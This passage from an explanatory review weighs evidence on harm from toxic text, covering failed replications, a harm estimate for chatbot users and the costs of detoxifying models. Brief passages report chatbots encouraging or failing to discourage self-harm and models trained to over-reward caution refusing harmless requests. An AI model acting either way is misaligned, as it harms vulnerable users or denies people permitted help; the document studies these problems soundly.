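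The replications also had weaknesses. They recruited men online without checking that they were paying attention, and some responded with irrelevant text when asked for a joke of their own. Removing those men made little difference to the results. A more serious problem is that participants rated even the neutral jokes as fairly sexist, about 3 to 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the two groups' experiences differed less than in 2013. In the second replication, the sexist set scored only 0.7 points higher than the neutral set. The gap was twice as large in the first replication, which makes it the better test, and its effect went in the opposite direction from the one expected.

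There is now little reason to believe the rape result, which was one of the main grounds for thinking that a few jokes could have grave consequences. The new results don't refute prejudiced norm theory as a whole, and the team did not repeat the earlier experiment on donations to a women's organisation.

### A minute of sexist comedy

Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) tested how both men and women respond to sexist humour in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*. In a preregistered experiment, 384 people watched about a minute of stand-up by the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. One clip included a rape joke and mocked women as oversensitive. The other was about babies on planes and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A pilot study had found the clips about equally offensive and equally funny, so the main difference was the sexism.

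The sexist clip had no effect on benevolent (protective) sexism in either men or women. Weber and colleagues had expected an increase. They acknowledge that hostile sexism might have been a better outcome to measure after jokes this harsh, and they don't count the result as strong evidence for or against prejudiced norm theory.

The study did find a small effect on ambition. Participants rated their interest in leading a group in an imaginary task, and the sexist clip affected men and women differently (p = 0.038). Among participants who saw it, women were less interested in leading than men (*d* = 0.37). There was no clear gap among those who saw the other clip.

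The most important comparison is between women who saw the sexist clip and women who saw the other one. The difference had a *d* of 0.31 and just missed significance (p = 0.052). The outcome was the answer to one question about a fictitious task, and only 154 participants were women. The experiment is worth repeating with several times as many women. Until then, the result is only weak evidence that sexist comedy discourages women.

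The idea that people take cues about which prejudices are acceptable may still be right on a larger scale. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, voters across the political spectrum agreed it had become more acceptable to express prejudice against groups he had targeted, such as immigrants and Muslims. PsyPost's *Donald Trump’s 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* describes a replication that found a similar shift after his 2024 victory. But an election is a far stronger signal than a joke, because it shows how millions of people voted.

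### Stereotype threat in maths tests

Stereotype threat is the fear of being judged by a negative stereotype about one's group. The best-known claim about it is that it lowers performance. If so, a chatbot that tells a girl that boys are better at maths could lower her marks even if she doesn't believe it, which would be a more concrete harm than a bad mood.

The psychologists Michael Johns, Toni Schmader and Andy Martens published a typical experiment on stereotype threat in 2005. According to a summary titled *Johns, Schmader, & Martens, 2005*, students worked on difficult maths problems that were described to one group as a problem-solving exercise and to two others as a maths test. One of the maths-test groups first heard a short explanation of stereotype threat and how it could affect women. Women who took the maths test without the explanation did much worse than the other women, with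 a *d* of −0.82. The study included only 45 women, and the 95 percent interval ran from −1.45 to −0.18.

The *Registered Replication Report* on this experiment, by Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues, covers eight direct replications with 1,502 participants. Among the 822 women, the effect was −0.006, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.14, which rules out anything close to the original result. Women scored lower than men on average, but how the researchers described the test didn't change the gap.

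The Russian-language commentary *СТЕРЕОТИПЫ НЕ ВЛИЯЮТ НА ЖЕНСКУЮ УСПЕШНОСТЬ В МАТЕМАТИКЕ?* quotes a later version of the report with nine replications and 1,709 participants, again with no effect. As with the jokes, an original author helped, in this case Schmader, who supplied the materials and gave detailed feedback on the plan. The replicators wrote new maths tests because they weren't sure the American questions would work in Europe. They concede that the new tests may have been too easy to produce the effect, but many participants ran out of time, which makes the difficulty hard to judge.

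*The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (2019) had already reported the same result from an experiment with 2,064 pupils in Dutch schools, mostly aged 13 and 14. To give the effect the best chance of appearing, the researchers chose classes of average to high achievers, tested boys and girls together, and gave some pupils instructions that invoked the stereotype and others instructions that said it didn't apply. Girls did equally well with either version. The effect didn't appear on the harder questions either, or among girls who cared more about maths, identified more strongly as girls or were more anxious about the subject.

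Earlier meta-analyses put the average effect on women and girls between 0.24 and 0.48. They included many small studies, and publication bias probably produced much of the effect they reported.

### Mary Murphy's reply

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who built part of his career on stereotype threat, now doubts the theory and has written about its "downfall". Mary Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, responds that critics have confused the experience of stereotype threat with one of its possible results. A woman in a room full of male physicists may worry that they think she is bad at maths. That worry is real whether or not she then scores lower on a test. If the test is easy, she may even do better than usual because she wants to prove them wrong.

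Murphy argues that stereotype threat lowers scores only when people feel at risk of being judged by the stereotype, the result matters to them, and the test is very hard. Murphy writes that many experiments didn't make sure these conditions were met, so their null results aren't surprising.

Murphy also thinks that instructions from the 1990s may no longer have the same effect, because schools and families have spent three decades countering the stereotype about women and maths, partly because of this research. Murphy cites a meta-analytic registered report, accepted for publication, which found that the effect on women's maths scores had shrunk over time while effects concerning race persisted.

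Murphy doesn't give the report's title. It may be a later version of a 2019 "cross-temporal" meta-analysis by Lewis and Michalak, which the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists under its "stereotype threat" tag.

A reader of toxic text can feel judged or unwelcome without performing any worse, and the failed replications of stereotype threat are not evidence against this. Murphy and colleagues have since published nine studies with more than 8,500 people, and found such worries in nearly every group they asked about, including groups defined by religion, weight and political views. These studies are evidence of distress, but people who cite stereotype threat as a reason to worry about toxic text usually have lost marks and careers in mind.

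A critic commenting on Murphy's article objects that this changes the subject. The 1995 paper that introduced the term defined stereotype threat as the risk of *confirming* a stereotype, and the critic thinks a different idea should have a different name. Another commenter, who worked on the early research, replies that the theory was first about Black students' grades and dropping out of school, and that test scores came later. That may be true, but grades are also an outcome, so this doesn't help show that the experience matters when performance stays the same.

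The argument about conditions is weaker. The Dutch team included several of the conditions that the theory required and still found no effect, although the pupils' marks didn't depend on the test. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019) describes an analysis of 212 experiments with more than 10,000 adults. Effects were smaller in the studies that most resembled real high-stakes tests, but they should have been larger if high stakes made the threat worse. However, fewer than a tenth of the experiments offered any incentive to do well, so truly high stakes remain hard to study.

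A theory is hard to test if its supporters can explain any null result by pointing to a missing condition. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replications, argues that supporters need to specify in advance when the effect should appear.

Cultural change could explain why the effect faded, but so could better methods. If the early results were mostly flukes from small samples, the average would also have fallen as studies got larger. Murphy's best evidence for cultural change is the contrast between gender and race. Methods improved in research on both, so if only the effect on women faded, better methods can't be the whole explanation.

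The evidence on race is less settled. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated the standard procedure at a historically Black university and found no effect on students' performance, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. Black students may feel the threat least at such a university, so the result might not apply elsewhere.

A much larger test could help decide the matter. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, planned to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites for *PSA005*, which would compare three ways of increasing the threat with three ways of reducing it. Testing several procedures would also address the complaint that failed replications used the wrong one. A comment on Inzlicht's website quotes a December 2024 update that the team was working on the final analyses. Murphy, whose name is on the plan, still described what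 seems to be the same study as in progress. The critic who commented under Murphy's article has offered to bet that the average effect will be smaller than a correlation of 0.10.

### How a small experiment exaggerates

Publication bias alone can make a small experiment's result look much larger than the true effect, so the original studies needn't have involved misconduct. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

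The Polish experiment on desensitisation is a useful example because it had 76 participants. With two groups of 38, the smallest difference that reaches significance is about

$$d_{\min}\approx 1.99\sqrt{\frac{1}{38}+\frac{1}{38}}\approx 0.46.$$

Suppose that reading hateful comments raises prejudice by a *d* of 0.2. The experiment then has only about a 13 percent chance of getting a significant positive result. Any such result will be at least 2.3 times the true effect, and the average will be about 0.57, nearly three times the true effect.

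The effect on willingness to accept minorities in that experiment was 0.469, barely above the minimum. That figure may be exaggerated, but a true effect of 0.5 would often produce a similar result, and the experiment is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. A replication would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

The same problem affected the maths study. Judging by its confidence interval, the study of 45 women could have produced a significant result only if the measured difference was about 0.6 or more. Even if the true effect was 0.24 to 0.48, as the meta-analyses estimated, the study would have had to overestimate it to reach significance.

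### The closest thing to a replication on desensitisation

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the experiment by Soral and colleagues, although its result is one of the most frequently cited on hate speech. The closest study is *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), by Dominik Puchała, Michał Bilewicz and Aleksandra Świderska. Bilewicz also worked on the original experiment.

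Reclaimed slurs are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. In the first experiment described in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026), 489 heterosexual Poles thought they were evaluating software that cleans up recordings of crowds. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people. Others heard an anti-gay slur, which they believed came either from a pride parade or from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated how offensive they found new, plainly hostile statements and answered questions about accepting gay people as neighbours or relatives.

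Conservatives and moderates who had heard the slur in the pride setting found the hostile statements less offensive, and were less accepting of gay people, than those who had heard neutral remarks. Among liberals, the drop in sensitivity wasn't significant. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 242 conservatives.

This makes desensitisation more believable than it was in 2018. The samples were larger, and the split by politics counts against the objection that people only use the rating scale differently, since a change in scale use should affect liberals too. But the difference between the political groups may be less clear than it looks, because similar effects can produce a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other.

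The finding is also slightly different, because the result Petrova describes concerns slurs in a friendly setting, where listeners may conclude that the word is no longer offensive. The studies come from overlapping teams in the same country, so an independent replication is still missing.

The third experiment measured the mood of 181 gay Poles before and after they listened to the recordings. Their mood fell about as much after reclaimed slurs as after ordinary hate speech, but they didn't feel less powerful or more ashamed of being gay. This fits the experiment in which racist tweets distressed Black Americans, and it suggests that hearing a slur can hurt even when the speaker means no harm.

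*Neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brain's empathy responses* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a small brain-imaging experiment in which Polish participants had weaker brain responses to stories about other people's suffering after exposure to hate speech. Weaker brain responses don't necessarily change behaviour, so this is better evidence for the proposed mechanism, desensitisation, than for the harm.

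The other study, *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, is a registered report on fake news. Using a larger and newer set of headlines, it replicated the finding that people condemn a false headline less after seeing it several times. Repetition might also make slurs seem less wrong. However, a false headline may become more acceptable because it starts to feel true, and that explanation may not apply to insults, which can hurt even readers who don't believe them.

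### The dispute over violent video games

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether violent video games make people aggressive, and they have relied on correcting old studies instead of running better ones. In 2010, Craig Anderson and colleagues combined studies of more than 130,000 people and concluded that the games increase aggression. In the experiments they considered soundest, the correlation with aggressive behaviour was about 0.21, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.43.

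Christopher Ferguson, a persistent critic of Anderson, argued that journals had favoured positive results and that laboratory measures of aggression, such as how loud a blast of noise people choose for an opponent, predict real violence poorly. His 2015 meta-analysis of 101 studies of children and adolescents found a correlation of 0.06 between video games and aggression. The two averages cover different sets of studies, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference is due to bias.

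In 2017, Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed Anderson's data with several newer corrections for publication bias, and the effect of violent games on aggressive behaviour in experiments became very small. Anderson, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman responded with other corrections, which reduced the effect less, and argued that it was still large enough to worry about.

Experts can start from the same experiments and disagree about whether an effect is worth worrying about, depending on which correction they trust. Anderson's team had originally used trim and fill, which suggested little bias. In the Campbell review of hateful content, the same method erased the average effect on attitudes. Neither result is strong evidence. There are far fewer experiments on hateful text than on games, so statistical corrections are even less likely to settle the question, and a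 few large preregistered experiments would help more.

### Findings by status

FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful repeat of a 2017 study. According to the title, seeing people as less than human makes others more willing to harm them for gain, but not more willing to harm them because they supposedly deserve it. People who commit hate crimes often think their victims deserve it, so the finding may apply less to them than it first appears.

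The table sorts the main findings by how well they held up when repeated. "Untested" means that nobody seems to have published a direct replication, although other evidence may support the finding.

| Finding | Status | Evidence from repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure to a false headline makes people condemn it less | Replicated | Registered report with new headlines |
| Dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them for gain | Replicated | One successful repeat in the FORRT database |
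| Biased autocomplete shifts writers' opinions | Replicated by an overlapping team | Two preregistered experiments on new topics |
| Stereotyped errors in image search upset women | Replicated by the same team | Larger follow-up with more objects |
| Sexist jokes make hostile men more willing to commit rape | Failed | Two preregistered replications, 530 men |
| Stereotype threat lowers women's maths scores | Failed | Eight replications, 822 women; also no effect in Dutch schools |
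| Stereotype threat lowers Black students' scores | Unsettled | No effect at one historically Black university; large study unfinished at last report |
| Reading hate speech desensitises people and makes them more prejudiced | Untested | Similar result for reclaimed slurs, from an overlapping team |
| Racist tweets distress Black readers | Untested | Similar drop in mood among gay Poles who heard slurs |
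| Sexist comedy lowers women's interest in leading | Untested | One experiment with a borderline result |
| Hiding toxic posts makes people's own posts less toxic | Untested | One preregistered field experiment |
| Openly hateful AI text changes readers' attitudes or conduct | Untested | No original experiment to repeat |

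## Estimating the total harm

A small harm adds up to a large total if it reaches enough people. An estimate of the total therefore has to combine how often people meet toxic text with what the text does to them:

$$H = N \times k \times \Delta \times t \times b \times c$$

*N* is the number of people exposed, *k* is the number of exposures per person, Δ is the average change per exposure in standard deviations, *t* is how long the change lasts, and *b* is how bad a change of that size and duration is. *c* is the share of the harm that would not have happened without the text. If someone who gets a racist joke from a chatbot would have read the same joke on a forum that evening, the chatbot added little harm.

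Researchers already use formulas like this for other AI risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. It does this with and without AI, and counts only the difference as harm from AI.

At most, a toxicity score helps estimate *N* and *k*. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving the score need not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to real outcomes. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

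### Low, middle and high cases

The example below estimates how much distress ChatGPT's users experience in a year from toxic text they did not ask for. It measures harm in "lost days", where one lost day is as bad as losing an ordinary day of life. Only the number of users is a reported figure.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Reported by OpenAI |
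| Conversations per user per year | 250 | 250 | 250 | Assumed |
| Share of conversations with unsolicited toxic text | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Assumed |
| People exposed (*N*) | 3.0 million | 29.6 million | 265 million | Calculated |
| Exposures each (*k*) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.13 | Calculated |
| Rise in distress per exposure (Δ) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Duration (*t*) | 1 hour | 6 hours | 2 days | Assumed |
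| Lost days per standard deviation of distress per day (*b*) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Assumed |
| Share that would not have happened anyway (*c*) | 50% | 80% | 100% | Assumed |
| **Total lost days per year** | **about 160** | **about 120,000** | **about 60 million** | Calculated |

The middle value for Δ assumes that a fifth of the readers are targeted and feel one standard deviation worse, roughly as in the experiment with racist tweets, while the others are unaffected. The durations range from a brief upset to a bad mood that lasts into the next day, as in the diary studies. The values for *b* and *c* are little more than guesses.

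In the middle case, the total is about 330 years of life, or 9 seconds per user. The high case is 72 minutes per user, and the low case is a hundredth of a second.

The high total is 384,000 times the low one. The rate of toxic conversations accounts for a factor of 100 in that gap, the duration for 48, Δ for 10, *b* for 4 and *c* for 2. Data on the rate of unsolicited toxic text in a company's own logs, and a survey that asks people how they feel an hour, a day and a week after such a reply, would therefore help more than better experiments on how upset people get. Nobody has published either. Knowing the rate alone would shrink the gap to a factor of about 3,840.

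The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats each uncertain quantity as log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and draws its value independently of the others. With the same method, if each range in the table covers the middle 95 percent of its curve, the total has a 95 percent range of about 3,500 to 2.7 million lost days.

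The range still spans a factor of about 750. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the range that experts find plausible is wider than a factor of 100, and by that standard 120,000 is not a usable estimate. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying which inputs to measure. It also covers only passing distress, leaving out changes in attitudes or conduct and the rare reader who is seriously harmed.

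### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total harm from toxic AI text. The closest attempts estimate how often people get a bad reply, and then either stop there or assume the other figures needed to calculate a total.

Yu and colleagues estimated how often a model produces harmful text that users ask for. They multiplied the share of harmful requests the model answers by how common such requests are in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, answered 4.9 percent of hateful or toxic requests in a benchmark, and such requests made up 0.14 percent of queries in WildChat, so the model would produce the requested text in about 7 of every 100,000 queries.

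Their published rate for violence and extremism is more than 100 times the rate for hate, but their inputs give about 150 per 100,000 queries, which is only about 22 times as high. The results for violence and sexual content appear to have been swapped.

Yu and colleagues estimated that a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year faces roughly $10,000 a year in liability for copyright infringement. They could estimate a dollar amount because courts award damages for infringement, but there is no comparable amount for an insult.

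Mengesha and colleagues studied a more serious harm. They estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The estimate rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which users sought such support rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a reply fell from 60 to about 33 percent.

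These totals are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the shares of bad replies from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm and applied them to all conversations on those subjects. The estimate also counts replies, not people harmed. At the other extreme, the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, contained two matching cases for 2024. The number of people harmed could be almost anywhere between 2 and 2.4 million.

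Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and weighted the failures by severity and estimated use. For suicide attempts that resulted in injury, they put the "potential-harm burden" of an OpenAI model at about 14 times that of an Anthropic model, although each model fell short of a good response in 12.5 percent of cases. The gap comes from the assumed reach of the two services, 59 percent for ChatGPT and 3 percent for Claude. They state that the burden doesn't estimate how many people are harmed, but the example shows that exposure can affect a total much more than a model's behaviour does.

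### How a tiny shift could matter

The total distress is the average distress per reader multiplied by the number of readers. A small average change can also have a surprisingly large effect on rare conduct such as harassment, but for a different reason.

Suppose that hostility towards a group follows a bell curve, and that only people more than 3 standard deviations above the average harass its members. That is about 135 people in every 100,000. If toxic text makes everyone more hostile by 0.02 standard deviations, and the change lasts, then people who used to be at 2.98 now reach the threshold:

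$$1-\Phi(3.00)\approx 0.00135 \qquad 1-\Phi(2.98)\approx 0.00144$$

The number of adults who harass others rises to about 144 per 100,000, an increase of nearly 7 percent. In a country with 100 million adults, a shift that almost no experiment could detect would therefore add about 9,000 people who harass others.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the shift in attitudes lasts all year. If the shift fades after a week, and harassment is equally likely in any week, the increase over a year is about 0.2 per 100,000 instead of 9. Most experiments on hateful text measured attitudes within minutes of reading, so they can't show which figure is closer.

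For the harassment rate to rise, the shift also has to reach the most hostile people. An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that 1 percent of people shift by 2 standard deviations and nobody else changes. If those people are a random 1 percent, the rate more than doubles, from 135 to about 292 per 100,000. If they were all less hostile than average to begin with, none of them reaches the threshold and the rate doesn't change. The experiment with hateful Facebook comments suggested that people who already disliked the group reacted most, which would make the effect on harassment larger than the simple calculation implies. But the most hostile people may have already seen so much hate that a little more has no effect on them.

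It is also hard to tell whether a shift of 0.02 is real. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Even then, a few participants who guessed the purpose and adjusted their answers could produce a difference that small. Correlational studies are even less reliable for this, because in large datasets nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else, which psychologists call the crud factor. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that these correlations can reach 0.10 in some fields, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2, or ten times the shift in the example.

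For unsolicited chatbot output, a shift of 0.02 in everyone is also far too high an assumption, because most users never see toxic text. In the middle case above, about 2.5 percent of users see some in a year. If each of them became 0.1 standard deviations more hostile, that would match the approximate effect of ten days of hostile political posts in the field experiment on X. A permanent change of that size would raise the rate of harassment among all users by about 1.3 per 100,000, and a change lasting a week would raise it by 0.02 per 100,000. One reply probably has less effect than ten days of posts, so even these figures are likely too high.

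### The debate over small effects

Psychologists have argued about when a small effect deserves attention. Funder and Ozer (2019) say in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a correlation of 0.05 (a *d* of about 0.1) is very small for a single event but can have real consequences "in the not-very long run".

Funder and Ozer's main example comes from baseball. The psychologist Robert Abelson calculated in 1985 that a player's batting skill correlates at only 0.056 with the result of a single attempt to hit the ball. But a player gets about 550 attempts in a season, and over that many attempts the difference between a good and a poor batter is worth millions of dollars in salary. Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to an agreeable student who has 20 social encounters a day and so reaches 550 in less than a month. They also apply it across people, using the example of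 a political advert that 30 million viewers each see once.

Funder and Ozer also object to squaring correlations, the usual way to calculate how much of the difference between people a factor accounts for. A correlation of 0.4 is twice as large as one of 0.2, but squaring makes it look four times as large. By that argument, saying that online hate accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in people's life satisfaction makes the link sound weaker than it is.

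In a 2022 article, Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Jason Rentfrow called small effects "the indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychology. They argued that many small causes together produce complex behaviour, much as many genes together influence a trait, and that a preference for large effects encourages researchers to exaggerate.

Primbs and colleagues reply that geneticists have a finite list of genes that they can measure accurately, while psychologists have neither a full list of causes nor such precise measures. They also think journals select for statistical significance rather than effect size. Their most relevant objection is that anyone who claims a small effect accumulates has to show that it does. Researchers on implicit bias, for example, have long claimed that its effects build up, but Primbs and colleagues say these researchers haven't produced evidence of this.

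Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worry that researchers have gone from dismissing every small effect to accepting every one as important. Of the 48 works that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to argue that an effect was important, and none considered any counterargument. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to list what could make an effect larger or smaller outside the laboratory, and then argue for how those factors balance out.

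The two sides may now be closer than this suggests. According to Pangea Lab's *“Hot Paper” Spotlight*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow proposed in 2024 that researchers either use benchmarks suited to the context or give up benchmarks. Primbs and colleagues had also asked researchers to judge effects in context, for instance against the cost of an intervention.

The harm from toxic text can be added up across many replies, or it might build up in one person over time. If a reply upsets people by 0.2 standard deviations on average, then a million such replies do a million times as much harm, and we need no further evidence of accumulation. Some people may still think that a moment's annoyance counts for nothing, however many people feel it. But the claim that repeated exposure gradually makes one person more prejudiced is a prediction about how minds change, and Primbs and colleagues are right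 that it needs its own evidence.

### Why the average hides the worst cases

Funder and Ozer mention a programme that raised students' grades by an average of 0.1 points on a 4-point scale. The statistician Andrew Gelman noted that this could mean a full point for a tenth of the students and nothing for the rest. Similarly, a small average harm from toxic text could mean much larger harm to a few readers and none to the rest.

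One example in the dispute over small effects is a study in which aspirin had a correlation of only 0.03 with avoiding another heart attack, yet prevented 85 attacks among 10,845 people. Primbs and colleagues repeat Christopher Ferguson's objection, which compares aspirin to a bulletproof vest. A vest has a huge effect on people who get shot but almost none on average, because most people are never shot. Primbs and colleagues add that psychologists rarely fill their studies with people who couldn't benefit from a treatment, so a small average effect in psychology may simply be a small effect.

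In research on toxic text, a small average effect could well hide a large effect on a few people. Studies of bystanders include many people whom a hateful comment will never persuade, and studies of the general public include many whom it doesn't target.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) proposes defining a text's toxicity for a group as a weighted average over its readers, in which vulnerable or directly targeted readers can count for more. If 10 of 1,000 readers are targeted and each feels one standard deviation worse, while the rest are unaffected, the plain average is 0.01 standard deviations. Counting each targeted reader ten times as much raises the average to about 0.09.

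How much weight to give each group's harm is a moral choice, and people choose differently. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which measures how unequally the harm from recorded AI incidents falls on different groups, ranks harm to the general public as more severe than harm to vulnerable groups. Estimating each group's distress separately and then adding the results makes it clearer how much of the total harm comes from the evidence and how much from the weights.

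Some evidence suggests that the same AI text is riskier for vulnerable readers, although it concerns advice, not insults. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading chatbots to questions about health and money, and had another AI model rate their safety from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the rating model was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example poor, isolated and chronically ill, the scores fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The exact scores depend on the rating model, and the study did not test whether following the advice caused harm.

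Exposure is also uneven. In the platform experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), the intervention reduced exposure to toxic posts by the largest percentage among users who had previously seen the most. If heavily exposed people are also the most easily hurt, multiplying averages underestimates the total harm. Suppose nine people each see one hateful post and lose 0.1 units of well-being, while a tenth sees 11 and loses 1 unit from each. The total loss is 11.9 units, but multiplying ten people by the average number of posts seen (2) and the average person's loss per post (0.19 units) gives 3.8.

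Children and people in crisis are the most important cases. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the well-known suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers, and that services with AI characters are popular among them. Their own estimate does not distinguish between users by age, and they suggest making separate estimates for teenagers.

Even very rare deaths could account for most of the total harm. Suppose that one unsolicited toxic reply in a million leads to a death that shortens a life by 40 years. The 30 million replies in the middle case would then cause 30 deaths and about 438,000 lost days, more than three times the days lost to all the ordinary distress. At one death per 100 million replies, the deaths would add only about 4,400 lost days. No evidence shows which rate is closer to the truth, and no experiment could. Investigating individual cases would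 be more useful here than measuring another average.

### Whether repeated exposure adds up or wears off

The tenth insult a person reads may hurt more than the first, less, or about the same. Anvari and colleagues describe how a stereotype might do more damage in daily life than in an experiment, because a person meets many people who believe it. But they also list reasons it might do less: people get used to a repeated stimulus, their mood tends to return to its usual level, and someone who faces a stereotype may try hard to disprove it.

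These possibilities lead to very different totals. If each hateful post makes a reader 0.02 standard deviations more prejudiced and nothing fades, 50 posts add up to a full standard deviation. If each post has only 80 percent of the effect of the one before, the total can never exceed

$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.8}=0.1,$$

however many posts the person reads.

The evidence on hateful text doesn't show whether the effect more often levels off as exposure increases or appears only above a threshold. In the German Facebook experiment, six hateful comments had no clear effect beyond that of two, which suggests that the effect levels off. Among content moderators, only those who saw distressing material every day were clearly more distressed, which suggests a threshold. Both patterns could be real, because the experiment measured beliefs about public opinion and the moderator study measured symptoms.

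As readers become desensitised to toxic text, their distress could fall while their prejudice grows. The formula therefore needs separate terms for distress and prejudice.

Some consequences can also outlast the feeling that caused them. Funder and Ozer imagine someone who comes home tired from work every day and is slightly more likely to snap at their spouse. The tiredness is gone by morning, but two years of slightly more frequent arguments may damage the marriage. Similarly, a teenager could recover from each racist comment within a day and still end up avoiding the places where people post them.

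Accumulation hardly matters for most chatbot users, because even at the high rate they get an unsolicited toxic reply only about once every four years, and the baseball analogy applies only after hundreds of repetitions. Someone who sees one hateful post a day on social media, whether written by a person or a machine, reaches 550 in a year and a half. A person whose AI companion is abusive every evening would reach 550 just as fast, and such users would be the best group for a study of repeated exposure.

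## What it costs to reduce toxic output

Developers can make a model less toxic, but every common method also blocks or damages some harmless text. The groups that toxic text attacks bear much of this harm, because the tools often misclassify their dialects, or even the groups' names, as abuse.

### Filtering, preference training and screening

Developers can filter the training data by scoring web text with a classifier and discarding whatever scores above a threshold. This also removes harmless text that the classifier misjudges. Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. A model trained on little abusive text may also be worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which filtering made models worse at this and at answering most kinds of questions.

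Preference training comes later. People or another AI compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Human raters have to read toxic text, which can distress them. If raters reward caution too much, the model starts refusing harmless requests. Li and colleagues cite evidence that such training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and that later fine-tuning can accidentally undo the effect.

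Screening blocks whatever a classifier or guard model flags in the user's messages or the model's replies, without changing the model. A false alarm can end a harmless conversation, and any toxic text the screening misses still gets through.

A classifier's errors are harder to notice when developers use it both to clean the training data and to grade the model. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data, in addition to those that used it for evaluation. If Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, a model that can no longer write in that dialect will get a better score.

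### Early evidence of bias against dialects

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. It flagged 46.3 percent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in English more typical of white Americans. The labelling was part of the problem. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

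Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that the bias carries over to models that write text. They detoxified GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method.

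Xu and colleagues attribute this to how people build toxicity datasets. Annotators who don't know the dialect misread it as rude, and many abusive comments mention minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of abuse.

Welbl and colleagues reported similar side effects in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Their detoxified models covered the topics and dialects of marginalised groups less well. They also warned that automatic toxicity scores were already so low that reducing them further might worsen the side effects without making the text seem less toxic to people.

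### Bias in current tools

Newer models still call African American English toxic more often than standard English. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 pairs of messages with the same content in each dialect. Eighteen of the models called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The gap in Sap and colleagues' test was 37 points, but the texts in the two tests were too different for a direct comparison. Törnberg created the African American English versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not resemble what people write.

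Some of the apparent bias against text that mentions a group comes from the tests. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the group, the excess fell to 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8).

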